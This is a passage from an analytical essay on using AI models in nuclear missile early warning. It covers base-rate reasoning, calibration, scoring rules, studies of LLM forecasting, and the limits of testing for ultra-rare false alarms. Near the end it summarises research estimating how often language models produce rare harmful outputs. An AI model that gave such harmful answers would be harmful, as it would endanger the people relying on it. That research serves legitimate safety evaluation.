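Other differences may never appear in the data. Barrett discusses proposals to put conventional warheads on American long-range missiles. These missiles would follow the same kind of path as nuclear ones. Even if Russian satellites and radars established that there was only one missile and that it would not strike Russia, Russian leaders might still suspect that it carried a nuclear warhead meant to explode high above the country and disable its electronics. A similar fear apparently explains why the single Norwegian rocket of 1995 got such high-level attention. Better classification of images or radar data would not have revealed what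 either one carried.

Waiting usually improves the data but leaves less time to decide. Marsh noted that the first satellite reports could take longer if the system paused to distinguish a natural event from a launch. One more minute of tracking would take up at least a third of the president's decision time for a submarine-launched missile, and a much smaller share for a land-based one.

A detector has a different ROC curve at each moment of a missile's flight, and the curve generally improves as the detector collects more data. Better software could reach today's accuracy earlier in the flight, or greater accuracy at the same point. A government would have to choose how to divide the improvement between speed and accuracy.

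An AI model that produced the same assessments sooner could prevent some false alarms from becoming dangerous. In Barrett's model of a crisis, minor alarms become as serious as mid-level ones if officers can't resolve them before the last moment to launch a retaliation. If 1% of NORAD's roughly 143 yearly missile display conferences on possible threats lasted too long, they would add about 1.4 serious alarms a year, more than the 0.86 threat assessment conferences a year.

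### Measured results from similar detectors

Computer security is a discouraging precedent. Erbacher says intrusion detectors reduced false positives at most tenfold in the nearly 20 years after Axelsson's paper, while network traffic grew more than tenfold. He calculated that a typical detector, which wrongly flags 0.37% of data packets, would raise about 443,000 false alerts an hour on a network receiving 2.5 terabytes a day. An analyst can check about 12 alerts an hour, so each shift would need nearly 37,000 analysts.

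The calculation treats every packet as a separate decision, and Erbacher accepts that grouping packets into sessions makes the problem less severe. Missile warning also has an advantage over computer security, because a large rocket can't hide its heat the way an intruder can imitate ordinary network traffic. The comparison shows that two decades of better algorithms don't necessarily bring a thousandfold improvement, but we can't use it to predict how many false alarms a missile classifier would raise.

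A more encouraging result comes from nuclear test monitoring, where a program called NET-VISA uses Bayesian inference to find the set of events that best explains the signals from different stations. It allows for the chance that a station missed an event or reported a false one. Older software used hand-made rules to join signals into events. Arora, of the company Bayesian Logic, reported that NET-VISA could cut missed events by a factor of two to three without raising the rate of false events. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) gives a similar figure, a 60% reduction in missed events.

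A model that misses fewer attacks without raising more false alarms discriminates better, but its alerts are only slightly more credible if the system already detected 99% of attacks. To help with the base-rate problem, engineers would have to use the better discrimination to reduce false alarms instead.

Seismic monitoring is also easier in some ways. Analysts confirm about 130 events a day, most of them natural, so developers have many examples to learn from and many chances to find errors. The first automatic list of events can take up to an hour, and analysts then review the later lists by hand. NET-VISA's record is therefore little evidence of how often it would falsely report a nuclear explosion, or of how well it would support decisions made within minutes. The program has also taken years to develop. It began running continuously at the test-ban treaty's data centre in 2012, and *Software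 Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA to Incorporate Long Term* (Shashkin, 2025) describes further changes to it.

Waveform matching, a related seismic method, compares new signals with a library of earlier ones, so it can't detect an event in a place with no recorded history. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* calls the ability to detect such events crucial for nuclear monitoring, and combines matching with a general physical model that also works in new places. A missile classifier trained on test launches would have the same weakness as waveform matching if an enemy used a new missile or launched from an unfamiliar place.

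Public research contains few measured results for missile launches. The satellite study with the SR-71 example calculated its detection rates from assumed signal strengths, without testing a sensor. At one decision a second, its false-positive probability of one in a million would mean about 32 false alarms a year.

Researchers have measured how well neural networks find small, faint objects in infrared images, but their figures are hard to apply to a warning system. *Deep learning based infrared small object segmentation* (2025), a survey, defines the false alarm rate as the number of wrongly marked pixels divided by all pixels, and reports it in millionths. A rate of ten millionths means about ten wrong pixels in a one-megapixel image. Converting that into alerts per year requires knowing how many images the satellite takes and how many consistent detections it needs before it reports a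 missile. The survey also predicts that future work will concentrate on models that can handle any type of scene, which suggests that current ones have trouble with unfamiliar backgrounds.

Small differences between these models may not mean much. *Revisiting the Scale Loss Function and Gaussian-Shape Convolution for Infrared Small Target* (2026) tested a model with and without one component of its training. Removing the component roughly doubled the false-alarm score on one set of images, from 9.95 to 20.42, but barely changed it on another, from 16.16 to 16.24. The paper attributes such variation mostly to chance in training and to the difficulty of each image set. If a contractor halves the score on a single test, the improvement might therefore be due to luck.

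Wildfire detection resembles missile warning more closely, because both use satellites that look for sudden heat and have to ignore reflected sunlight. *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* (2026) describes neural networks smaller than a megabyte that can run on the satellite. It tests them on data in which fire pixels are extremely rare, rather than on an artificially balanced set, and reports performance competitive with other methods. This is good evidence that a small model can search infrared images quickly for rare sources of heat. But fires are far more common than nuclear attacks, and most burn long enough for a satellite or a fire crew to check again.

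## What a better-calibrated model changes

A detector that only raises alerts leaves officers to work out how likely an attack is. A calibrated model could give them a probability that accounts for the base rate. In the running example, it would show 0.1% beside each alert. That would largely remove the base-rate fallacy, but officers would still get about 1,000 false alarms for each real one.

### Better labels on the same alerts

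A model that always gives the base rate is perfectly calibrated but useless for warning. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) describes the opposite case, a language model whose estimates were poorly calibrated but fairly useful for ranking. The model estimated its chance of solving each of 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it solved only nine conjectures, or 10%. Even so, a randomly chosen solved conjecture had a 71% chance of having a higher estimate than a randomly chosen unsolved one.

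A developer could recalibrate such estimates by replacing each stated probability with how often the event occurred in cases given that probability. This usually keeps the cases in the same order. When it does, a warning model's ROC curve doesn't change, and officers face the same tradeoff between missed attacks and false alarms. Recalibration makes an alert easier to interpret, but an alert becomes more likely to be real only if the model gets better at telling attacks from other events.

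Calibration also limits how often a model can give a high probability. Over a long period, a calibrated model's probabilities must add up to the number of attacks. If there were one attack per 1,000 years, the model could give a probability of 50% or more at most about twice in that time, 10% or more at most ten times, and 1% or more at most 100 times. If a model gave a 10% chance of attack once a year, either it would be badly calibrated or attacks would come at least once a decade on average.

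### Training on equal numbers of attacks and non-attacks

Learning algorithms often perform poorly on rare events. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the example of decision trees, which classify cases through a series of simple tests. If one class is rare, a standard method for simplifying the tree often removes every test, so the program assigns all cases to the common class. Developers therefore often train on a balanced set, with equal numbers of each class. The resulting probabilities are correct only if half of all cases are attacks.

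Elkan gives a formula for correcting them, as do Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*. In terms of odds, it is:

corrected odds = model's odds × (true prior odds ÷ prior odds in the training set)

The prior odds in a balanced set are 1, so the model's odds are simply the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a second model checks each alert in the running example, where the odds that an alert is real are about 1 to 1,000. Its developers trained it on equal numbers of false alerts and simulated real ones, and it gives a new alert a 99% probability of being real, or odds of 99 to 1. Multiplying those odds by 1/1,000 gives 0.099, so the alert has about a 9% chance of being real. A 99% chance would require a likelihood ratio of 99,000, because the odds would have to rise from 1/1,000 to 99.

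The table shows what the same output means at two different base rates. The last column is for a model that examines every ten-minute window instead of only the alerts, so its prior odds are about 1 to 53 million.

| Output after balanced training | Likelihood ratio | Chance of attack, prior odds 1 to 1,000 | Chance of attack, prior odds 1 to 53 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 9% | 1 in 531,000 |
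| 99.9% | 999 | 50% | 1 in 52,600 |
| 99.99% | 9,999 | 91% | 1 in 5,260 |
| 99.999% | 99,999 | 99% | 1 in 527 |

The last three outputs would all appear as 100% on a screen that showed whole percentages. For a model that checks alerts, however, the corrected chance that an alert is real ranges from 50% to 99% across those outputs. A calibration error of less than a tenth of a percentage point on balanced test data can therefore change that chance by almost 50 percentage points.

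The correction assumes that only the base rate differs between training and service. Attacks and non-attacks must each look the same in both. Saerens and colleagues call this a natural requirement, which developers meet if they choose training examples only by class and not by what the data look like. Developers of a warning model would find that hard, because they have to simulate the attacks and have good reason to collect especially confusing false alarms for training.

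A crisis can also break the assumption. Suppose an increase in military exercises makes one confusing kind of event five times as common among false alerts as it was in training. The likelihood ratio for an alert of that kind would fall from 99 to about 20, and its chance of being real would fall from 9% to 2%. The formula would still give 9%, because it corrects only the base rate.

Saerens and colleagues also offer a method for estimating the base rate when it is unknown. It starts with the base rate from training, corrects the model's outputs, averages them to get a new base rate, and repeats until the estimate stops changing. They tested it with a neural network trained on balanced artificial data. When 10% of the new cases belonged to the first class, the method estimated 14.7% on average, while an older method estimated 18.1%. Correcting with the new method's estimate raised the network's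 accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% it reached with the true base rate.

An error of 4.7 percentage points is a good result for a class that makes up a tenth of the data, but it is 47 times a base rate of 0.1%. A missile-warning record also contains no attacks, so if the program estimated a rate above zero, it would be counting false alarms as fractions of an attack.

### Scores that barely register rare events

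Researchers usually judge probability forecasts by the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, use a standard formula that splits the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

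Reliability is the calibration error, so a lower value is better. Resolution is larger when the forecasts separate groups of cases where the event happens more often from groups where it happens less often. Uncertainty depends only on how common the event is.

A model that always gives the base rate has no calibration error and no resolution, so its Brier score equals the uncertainty term. A calibrated version of the detector in the running example would improve on that score by only about 0.1%, although it detects 99% of attacks and the other model detects none. The improvement is small because, even when the detector detects an attack, it would give a probability of only 0.1%, which is almost as far from 1 as the base rate is. A developer who compared only Brier scores would see hardly any difference between the two models.

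The score is just as insensitive to errors in small probabilities. If an event has a 0.1% chance and a forecaster states 1%, the expected score worsens by the square of the gap, or 0.000081. The forecast is ten times too high, yet it worsens the expected score by the same amount as stating 50.9% for an event with a 50% chance, an error few people would care about.

At the other end of the scale, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) point out in *AIA Forecaster* that raising a correct forecast from 99.5% to 99.9% improves its Brier score by only 0.000024. The same change raises the odds fivefold.

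*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) warns that Brier scores give too much weight to questions with a high base rate. If half of all events happen, a perfect forecaster scores 0.25 better per question than one who always predicts the base rate. If one in 1,000 happens, the advantage is 0.001. On a test that mixes both kinds of question, the common events would almost entirely determine the ranking.

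A logarithmic score is more sensitive to errors in small probabilities. It is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Stating 1% when the true probability is 0.1% lowers the expected score about 40 times as much as stating 50.9% when the true probability is 50%. But if a forecaster gives an event a probability of zero and it happens, the penalty is infinite, which is awkward when training a model.

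Developers can avoid the infinite penalty by setting a floor, but the model may then get the most reward for claiming that a rare event is impossible. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training AI forecasters by rewarding good predictions, analyses a logarithmic score with a floor of 0.001. Suppose the true chance of an event is 1 in 10,000. If the event happens, a forecast of zero and a forecast of 1 in 10,000 both get the floor score. If it doesn't happen, the forecast of zero scores slightly better.

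*AlphaBet* notes that the Brier score needs no floor and still rewards reporting the true probability. The incentive is tiny, though. In the same example, claiming the event is impossible would worsen the expected score by one part in 100 million.

### How well calibrated today's forecasters are

Most recent evidence on AI calibration comes from testing language models on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, gave five leading models 300 questions about events in October and November 2025, after the models' training data ended. The average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies ranged from 12 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 40 for GPT-5.2. Only Claude had a better Brier score than a constant forecast of 40%, the share of questions that resolved "yes".

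GPT-5.2's result may partly come from the wording of the prompt. Nel asked for a yes-or-no answer and then for confidence that the answer was "yes". Only one of GPT-5.2's 300 probabilities was below 50%, but about 65% of its answers were right, which it could not have achieved by nearly always answering "yes". It may often have reported its confidence in whichever answer it chose, in which case Nel scored a confident and correct "no" as a confident mistake.

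The lower end of Claude's scale is more relevant to missile warning. Claude gave 36 events probabilities below 10%, averaging about 5%, but seven of them (19%) happened. With so few events, the true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 36%, but the result still suggests that Claude's probabilities for unlikely events were too low.

Other tests have had better results. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports an average gap of five points or less for strong models and 6 to 20 points for weaker ones on 1,367 events. That test gave the models selected news, according to Alur and colleagues, while Nel gave them only the question and the rules for resolving it. Access to news may explain part of the difference in results, but the questions also differed.

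Alur and colleagues, at the investment firm Bridgewater, built a system in which ten AI agents search the news separately and a supervising agent resolves their disagreements. On 498 questions from a standard test, its Brier score was 0.108, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters, a difference that was not statistically significant. On 1,610 harder questions, it did worse than the market price, scoring 0.126 against 0.111. Li and colleagues allowed no searching and found a much smaller advantage over simple guessing. On recent questions from a set of 3,000, four Claude models beat a constant base-rate forecast by 0.024 to 0.033.

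Newer models were not reliably better in that study. Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly worse overall than Opus 4.1, and much worse on the 34 geopolitical questions, scoring 0.229 against the older model's 0.102 (lower is better). Thirty-four questions are too few to establish a trend, and Anthropic has released stronger models since. But a warning agency couldn't assume that an upgrade would improve the probabilities it cares about.

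The direction of the error also differs between these studies. Nel found overconfidence in all five models, and the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) lists overconfidence among the field's open problems. Alur and colleagues found that language models were underconfident. For example, a model might give 60% when the true chance was 85%. They corrected this by multiplying the logarithm of the odds by about 1.73, which pushes every forecast away from 50%.

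That correction helped most with forecasts between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80%. It makes large changes at the extremes, turning a forecast of 1% into about 1 in 2,900 and a forecast of 0.1% into about 1 in 157,000. The second change is a 157-fold reduction, and the Brier score could hardly show whether it was an improvement.

There is therefore very little public evidence about probabilities below 1%. Nel's lowest group runs from 0 to 10%, so it puts a forecast of 0.01% together with one of 9%. Good average calibration doesn't show that a model is accurate at such low probabilities. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), panels of language models estimated how often AI agents would succeed at cybersecurity tasks, with an average calibration error of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points. That is accurate enough for a success rate of 40%, but even 1.6 points is 16 times a probability of 0.1%. The panels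 also gave a range for each estimate, and only 39% to 80% of the ranges contained the true value, depending on the test.

### Events that have never happened

If a model gave thousands of events a 0.1% chance and about 0.1% of them happened, that wouldn't show that a 0.1% chance of nuclear attack was right. Calibration is a property of a group of forecasts, and this group would consist of forecasts about events like sports upsets and freak weather. The model might have learned how often those occur from many past examples, but have no comparable examples of nuclear attack.

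Forecasts of ordinary armed conflict are closer to the subject, but they also concern frequent events. *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026) uses 310 test cases from five countries at war or in serious unrest. A case counts as escalation if deaths over the next two weeks exceed the recent level by more than 30%, which happened in 21% of cases. A model can therefore be checked against about 65 escalations, compared with no nuclear attacks.

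Statisticians can sometimes estimate the chance of something that has never happened. The National Academies workshop summary describes a formula by I. J. Good and Alan Turing that estimates the probability of unseen items, such as words that have not yet appeared in a text, from how often other items have appeared. The formula requires counts of many different items, so it can't estimate the probability of a single yes-or-no event such as a nuclear attack.

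Testing a model on past nuclear crises would not solve this. Paleka and colleagues compare such tests to questions from a time traveller. If a traveller from 2035 asks whether humans will discover alien life before 2040, and already knows the answer, it must be yes, because nobody could confirm a no until 2040. Similarly, today's books record that the crises of 1962 and 1983 ended without a nuclear attack. A model trained on those books could give a low probability of attack for either crisis because its training data included the outcome, and researchers could not tell whether it would have judged the danger well at the time.

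### A base rate for the current situation

The best argument for a general AI model is that it could replace the fixed base rate with one suited to the current situation. This could change the result more than any plausible improvement in the sensors. An alert in the running example has a 0.1% chance of being real on average, but a 64% chance in a 20-day crisis with a 10% chance of attack. A model that correctly identified the situation would have high resolution as well as good calibration, and its warnings would be far more informative than those of a model with a fixed rate.

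To estimate the probability of an attack, the model would need information about whether the adversary's leaders intended to attack, whether they feared an attack themselves, and what orders their forces had received. It would also need a rough estimate of how often such situations lead to an attack. News reports contain little about leaders' intentions and fears or their forces' orders, and there are no historical examples of such a situation leading to an attack. Secret intelligence could help with intentions, but officers would then have to avoid counting it again when they judged the alert.

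Existing models seem weakest on this kind of question. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) found that language models traced the consequences of a conflict, such as its economic effects, more reliably than they interpreted ambiguous strategic intent.

Models may also rely on a country's reputation instead of current events. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) tested whether two language models, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o, could predict if conflict would escalate in 22 countries over the following 30 days. In the first test, the models received only the country's name and the period. Llama predicted escalation in all 210 cases from countries that get little English-language news coverage, though it occurred in only a quarter of them. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in the 120 cases from heavily covered countries, so it missed all five escalations that occurred, including the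 one in Israel in October 2023.

Giving the models recent figures on violence made their overall results worse. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the share of escalations caught with the share of warnings that were right, Llama's score fell from 0.37 to 0.25 and GPT-4o's from 0.33 to 0.17. A simple statistical formula that used eleven facts about recent violence, but not the country's identity, scored 0.40. Both language models date from 2024, so current ones may do better. Still, the results suggest that a fluent assessment of a crisis may contain little more than a fixed base rate for the country.

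More capable models can make worse forecasts when a trend may suddenly reverse. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, had 28 models forecast quantities such as territory and wealth in a simulated strategy game. The more capable models were more accurate over short periods (a rank correlation of 0.67 between capability and accuracy) but less accurate over the longest period (−0.42). They extended rapid growth too far and raised their highest estimates, so they made larger errors when the growth stopped. The same pattern appeared in forecasts of epidemics, house prices and hyperinflation.

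In one forecast of Brazilian inflation, Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but it still followed the trend, and its central estimates were about seven million times too high. On yes-or-no questions about the strategy game, the more capable models had better Brier scores, even over the longest period. An agency that chose a model by that score could pick one of the worst at judging extreme outcomes.

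Mobilisations and threats in a military crisis could similarly increase quickly and then subside. Nobody has shown that language models make the same error in crises, and Merrill and colleagues found no such effect when growth was steady or in influenza data. But a model that treated each step of escalation as a sign of many more would overestimate the base rate just when an alert was most believable.

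If the model's base rate is off by some factor, the odds that an alert is real are off by the same factor. The table shows this for a detector that catches 99% of attacks and raises one false alarm a year.

| Model's estimate for the next month | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.008% (the running example) | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% |
| 1% | 11% |
| 10% | 54% |

In the running example, a cautious model that never put the prior probability of an attack below 1% would raise the apparent chance that a routine alert was real from 0.1% to 11%. A prior of zero would be worse. Multiplying zero by any likelihood ratio gives zero, so the model's estimate would stay at zero during a real attack, even if every satellite and radar detected it.

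Errors as large as those in Nel's study would also matter in a crisis. If a model gave a 5% chance of attack over 20 days and the true chance was 19%, officers would think an alert had a 47% chance of being real when the true chance was 77%.

Officers could catch some of these errors if the model reported the base rate and the likelihood ratio separately instead of combining them into one probability. A balanced training set makes this easy, because the model's odds then equal the likelihood ratio. An officer who thought the model had misjudged the crisis could then substitute a different base rate and see how much the answer changed. A submarine-launched missile might leave no time for this, so officers would have to agree on the base rate before the alert.

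## Showing that a very low false-alarm rate is real

If a system really has only one false alarm per 1,000 years, as its developer promises, an alert in the running example is as likely to be real as false. Nobody can wait 1,000 years to check, so testers can only estimate an upper limit on the true rate from the alarm-free years they have seen.

### The rule of three

If false alarms come at random at a constant rate of *r* a year, the chance of *n* years without one is e^(−*rn*), where e is about 2.718. The higher the rate, the less likely a long quiet record becomes. Testers often take as their upper bound the rate at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

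e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* ≈ 3 and *r* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

By the rule of three, if a system has run for 20 years without a false alarm, the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate is 3 ÷ 20, or 0.15 a year. Lowering that bound to 0.001 a year would take about 3,000 years without a false alarm.

The 95% means that if the true rate were above the bound, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below the bound. The table shows how little a short record guarantees, assuming one attack per 1,000 years and 99% detection.

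| Years without a false alarm | 95% upper bound, false alarms per year | Chance that an alert is real at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.03% |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.7% |
| 300 | 0.01 | 9% |
| 3,000 | 0.001 | 50% |
| 300,000 | 0.00001 | 99% |

A system with a true rate of exactly one false alarm per 1,000 years would probably fail the 3,000-year test, because it has only a 5% chance of running that long without one. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true rate of about one false alarm per 28,500 years. If testers allowed one false alarm, they would need about 4,700 years of data instead of 3,000.

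A developer could replay 20 years of recorded sensor data through the software in far less than 20 years. If the software raised no false alarms, that would support an upper bound of 0.15 a year, but only for conditions like those in the recording. If the recording included only 60 days of severe crisis, when officers would most want to believe an alert, the bound for crisis conditions would be about 18 false alarms a year, or one per 20-day crisis. With a 10% chance of attack in such a crisis, the chance that an alert was real could be as low as 9%.

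### Evidence that the system detects attacks

The detection probability needs evidence too, and without recorded attacks, that evidence has to come from test launches and simulations. The rule of three also applies here, with launches instead of years. If a system detects 300 independent test launches in a row, the 95% upper bound on its chance of missing a launch is about 1%.

Data on 300 launches is much easier to collect than 3,000 years of data. But a test usually involves one or a few missiles from a known site, while an attack might involve hundreds, some from submarines, with the enemy jamming or destroying sensors. A system that detected every test could still fail in those conditions.

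The main danger would be the missed attack itself, since overestimating the detection probability does little harm to the credibility of an alert.

### Why testing can't reach the lowest rates

Aircraft engineers faced this problem because regulators wanted catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion hours of operation. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. It would run for an average of ten billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

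Butler and Finelli use "ultrareliability" to mean failure rates below one per ten million hours, or about one per 1,140 years. A warning system with one false alarm per 1,000 years would almost meet that standard.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion about programs that have run without failure. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate should give even odds that it will run for as long again without failing. Twenty years without a false alarm therefore justify even odds of another 20, and even odds of another 1,000 would require 1,000 years of evidence.

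An observer could believe in a much lower rate after a short test, but nearly all of that belief would have to come from something other than the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a customer wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000 hours. The customer essentially has to believe the program has those odds before the test begins.

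Such a belief could naturally come from a developer's past successes. Littlewood and Strigini apply the rule of succession, which also gave one of the estimates of the attack rate. If all ten of a developer's earlier systems met their targets, the chance that the next one will is 11 ÷ 12, which leaves about an 8% chance that it won't. Even this result assumes that the new system resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two programs are.

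Finding and fixing faults is a slow way to reach a very low failure rate, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a command and control system in which the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold as total running time rose almost twelvefold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A program with 100 such faults would fail about every 50 years, and fixing one would hardly change that.

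Developers could have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote, but this would not reduce the testing needed to prove that the system almost never fails. Butler and Finelli (1991) showed in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testers would have to prove that two versions almost never fail together, which takes as much testing as proving the system's low failure rate directly.

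These arguments don't set one limit for all software. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) objected to readers who had credited them with a fixed numerical limit. The limit depends on the system, the evidence testers can collect and what engineers already know about similar systems. Testers may be able to make a stronger claim about a program of a few lines than about a large neural network with the same test record.

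### When the calculation may be wrong

A developer who can't test a rate directly may calculate it from the rates of smaller faults. Marsh's double false alarm once in 19,500 years is a calculation of this kind, and it depends on the assumption that false alarms are unrelated. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that any such figure is only the probability of the event if the analysis is sound. The full probability has two parts:

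chance of the event = (chance if the analysis is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the report contains a serious flaw, and one chance in 1,000 of a catastrophe if it does. The chance that the report is seriously flawed and a catastrophe happens is then one in a million. The reader should therefore put the total chance of catastrophe at just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure.

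The same reasoning applies to a warning system. A developer calculates a rate of one false alarm in a million years, which would give an alert in the running example a 99.9% chance of being real. But if there is a 1% chance that the analysis is wrong and the true rate is 0.1 a year, the effective rate is:

(0.99 × 0.000001) + (0.01 × 0.1) = 0.001001 a year

The chance that an alert is real falls to about 50%. Almost all of the effective false-alarm rate comes from the possible flaw, so lowering the calculated rate to one false alarm in a billion years would make practically no difference.

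| Chance that the true rate is 0.1 a year | Effective false-alarm rate per year | Chance that an alert is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000001 | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.0001 | 91% |
| 1% | 0.001 | 50% |
| 10% | 0.01 | 9% |

The same 1% doubt has less effect when the claimed false-alarm rate is higher. If the developer had calculated one false alarm in 1,000 years, the doubt would lower the chance that an alert is real from 50% to 33%.

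The 1% is an assumption, but not an extreme one. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They also cite evidence that about 1–2% of the drug doses hospitals give are wrong, and that about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, largely from rounding and copying. Many of those errors were probably harmless, and none came from missile warning, so the figures are only a rough guide.

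Ord and colleagues suggest judging an analysis by examining its theory, model and calculations separately. In missile warning, the theory of how a rocket gives off heat is well established. The model is more doubtful, because it has to include everything that could cause a false alarm. Calculations can also contain hidden errors. A fault in a search program in the standard Java library went unnoticed for nine years because it appeared only with very large lists. A fault in warning software could likewise remain hidden until hundreds of objects appeared at once.

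When a calculated probability is already close to zero, a flawed analysis is more likely to have underestimated the danger than overestimated it, because almost any other value is higher. Ord and colleagues make this argument, though they agree that in general a flawed analysis might just as well have erred in the other direction. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies their argument to particle physics, where one physicist spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰. With a figure that small, practically all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the reasoning is wrong.

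More evidence can reduce the doubt but never remove it. If two analyses were independent and each had a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both were flawed would be 1 in 10,000. An alert would then have about a 99% chance of being real, provided that one sound analysis was enough to establish the rate. The analyses would not be independent if two teams based them on the same list of possible causes.

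Years without a false alarm are also evidence. If the true rate were 0.1 a year, a system would have only a 14% chance of going 20 years without one. Such a record would cut the 1% doubt to about 0.14% and raise the chance that an alert is real from 50% to 88%. Twenty years can't confirm a rate of one in a million years, but they are good evidence against a much higher rate.

### Shadow operation and simulation

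Developers can collect some of those years without risk by running a new model on live data alongside the existing system and sending its alerts only to testers. Three alarm-free years would lower the upper bound to one false alarm a year, the rate in the running example. Applying this bound to later use means assuming that later inputs will resemble those seen during the trial.

Running many copies of a warning system in parallel provides far less evidence than flying many aircraft. A thousand aircraft make separate flights, so together they collect experience a thousand times as fast as one. But a country has only one warning system. A thousand copies of its software reading the same satellite data would make the same mistakes at the same moments, so running them all for a year would provide only one year of experience.

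Simulation can supply more inputs. At one decision every ten minutes, 3,000 years contain about 158 million decisions. If each took a tenth of a second, one computer could run them all in six months. Butler and Finelli accept that fast testing of a slow system can in theory support claims of even ultra-low failure rates. But they warn that slower systems usually take longer to process each input, and that testers must also check that each answer is right.

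Computing has become much cheaper since then, and Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that the main doubt had shifted from whether enough tests could be run to whether the tests could be trusted. Testers have to trust the simulator and the procedure that marks each answer right or wrong. A simulator can include only the causes of false alarms that its designers thought of, in the proportions they chose. If it left out something that causes a false alarm every 50 years, 3,000 simulated years without a false alarm would not reveal it, and an alert would have about a 5% chance of being real.

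### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Importance sampling makes a simulation more efficient by producing dangerous inputs more often than they really occur, then giving each one less weight in the results. For example, a simulator could make a confusing pattern of sunlight 1,000 times as common as in reality and count each resulting false alarm as one-thousandth of an alarm. Three simulated years would then contain as many of these patterns as 3,000 real years. Testers need to know how common the pattern really is. If they underestimate its frequency tenfold, their estimate of the false alarms it causes will be ten times too low.

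Researchers have recently adapted such methods to estimate how often a language model will produce an output too rare to appear in ordinary tests. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used three small models and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs to measure how often different outputs occurred, and chose outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then tested how well each method could estimate those probabilities from only about 65,000 runs.

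The importance-sampling methods searched for inputs that made the chosen output more likely. Another method split the model's internal activity on each input into two parts, then recombined parts from different inputs to make billions of artificial cases, so it didn't need to find such an input. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both were better than ordinary random sampling.

Wu and Hilton could specify the exact probability of every input because they designed the inputs. Nobody can do this for every input a missile-warning system might receive. They also studied only outputs of a single word or part of a word, while the failures that worry developers usually involve long answers or actions.

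Later work found serious errors in both approaches for the rarest outputs. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero. Anyone who relied on a zero estimate of a warning system's false-alarm rate would conclude that every alert was certainly real. The recombination method tended to overestimate, because it treats the two parts of the model's activity as independent when they may not be.

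Parulekar and Liu propose breaking a rare event into a chain of more common ones. Six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance, for example, make a one-in-a-million event. Their estimates were less biased overall, but they varied more from one output to another, and some were far too low. The method also assumes a distribution for the model's internal activity, and the worst underestimates occurred where that distribution fitted the extremes badly.

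Language models can also give different answers to the same question. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, asked five models 313 harmful questions. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when asked each one once, but to 74% of them at least once when asked each one 10,000 times. To estimate the probability of a harmful answer with fewer attempts, they altered each model to make harmful answers more common and corrected for the change. They could then estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers.

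That efficiency applies to one question at a time. Angell and colleagues found that even an innocent rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. So if a language model summarised alerts for commanders, a low error rate on one report would be weak evidence of a low error rate on a slightly different one.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

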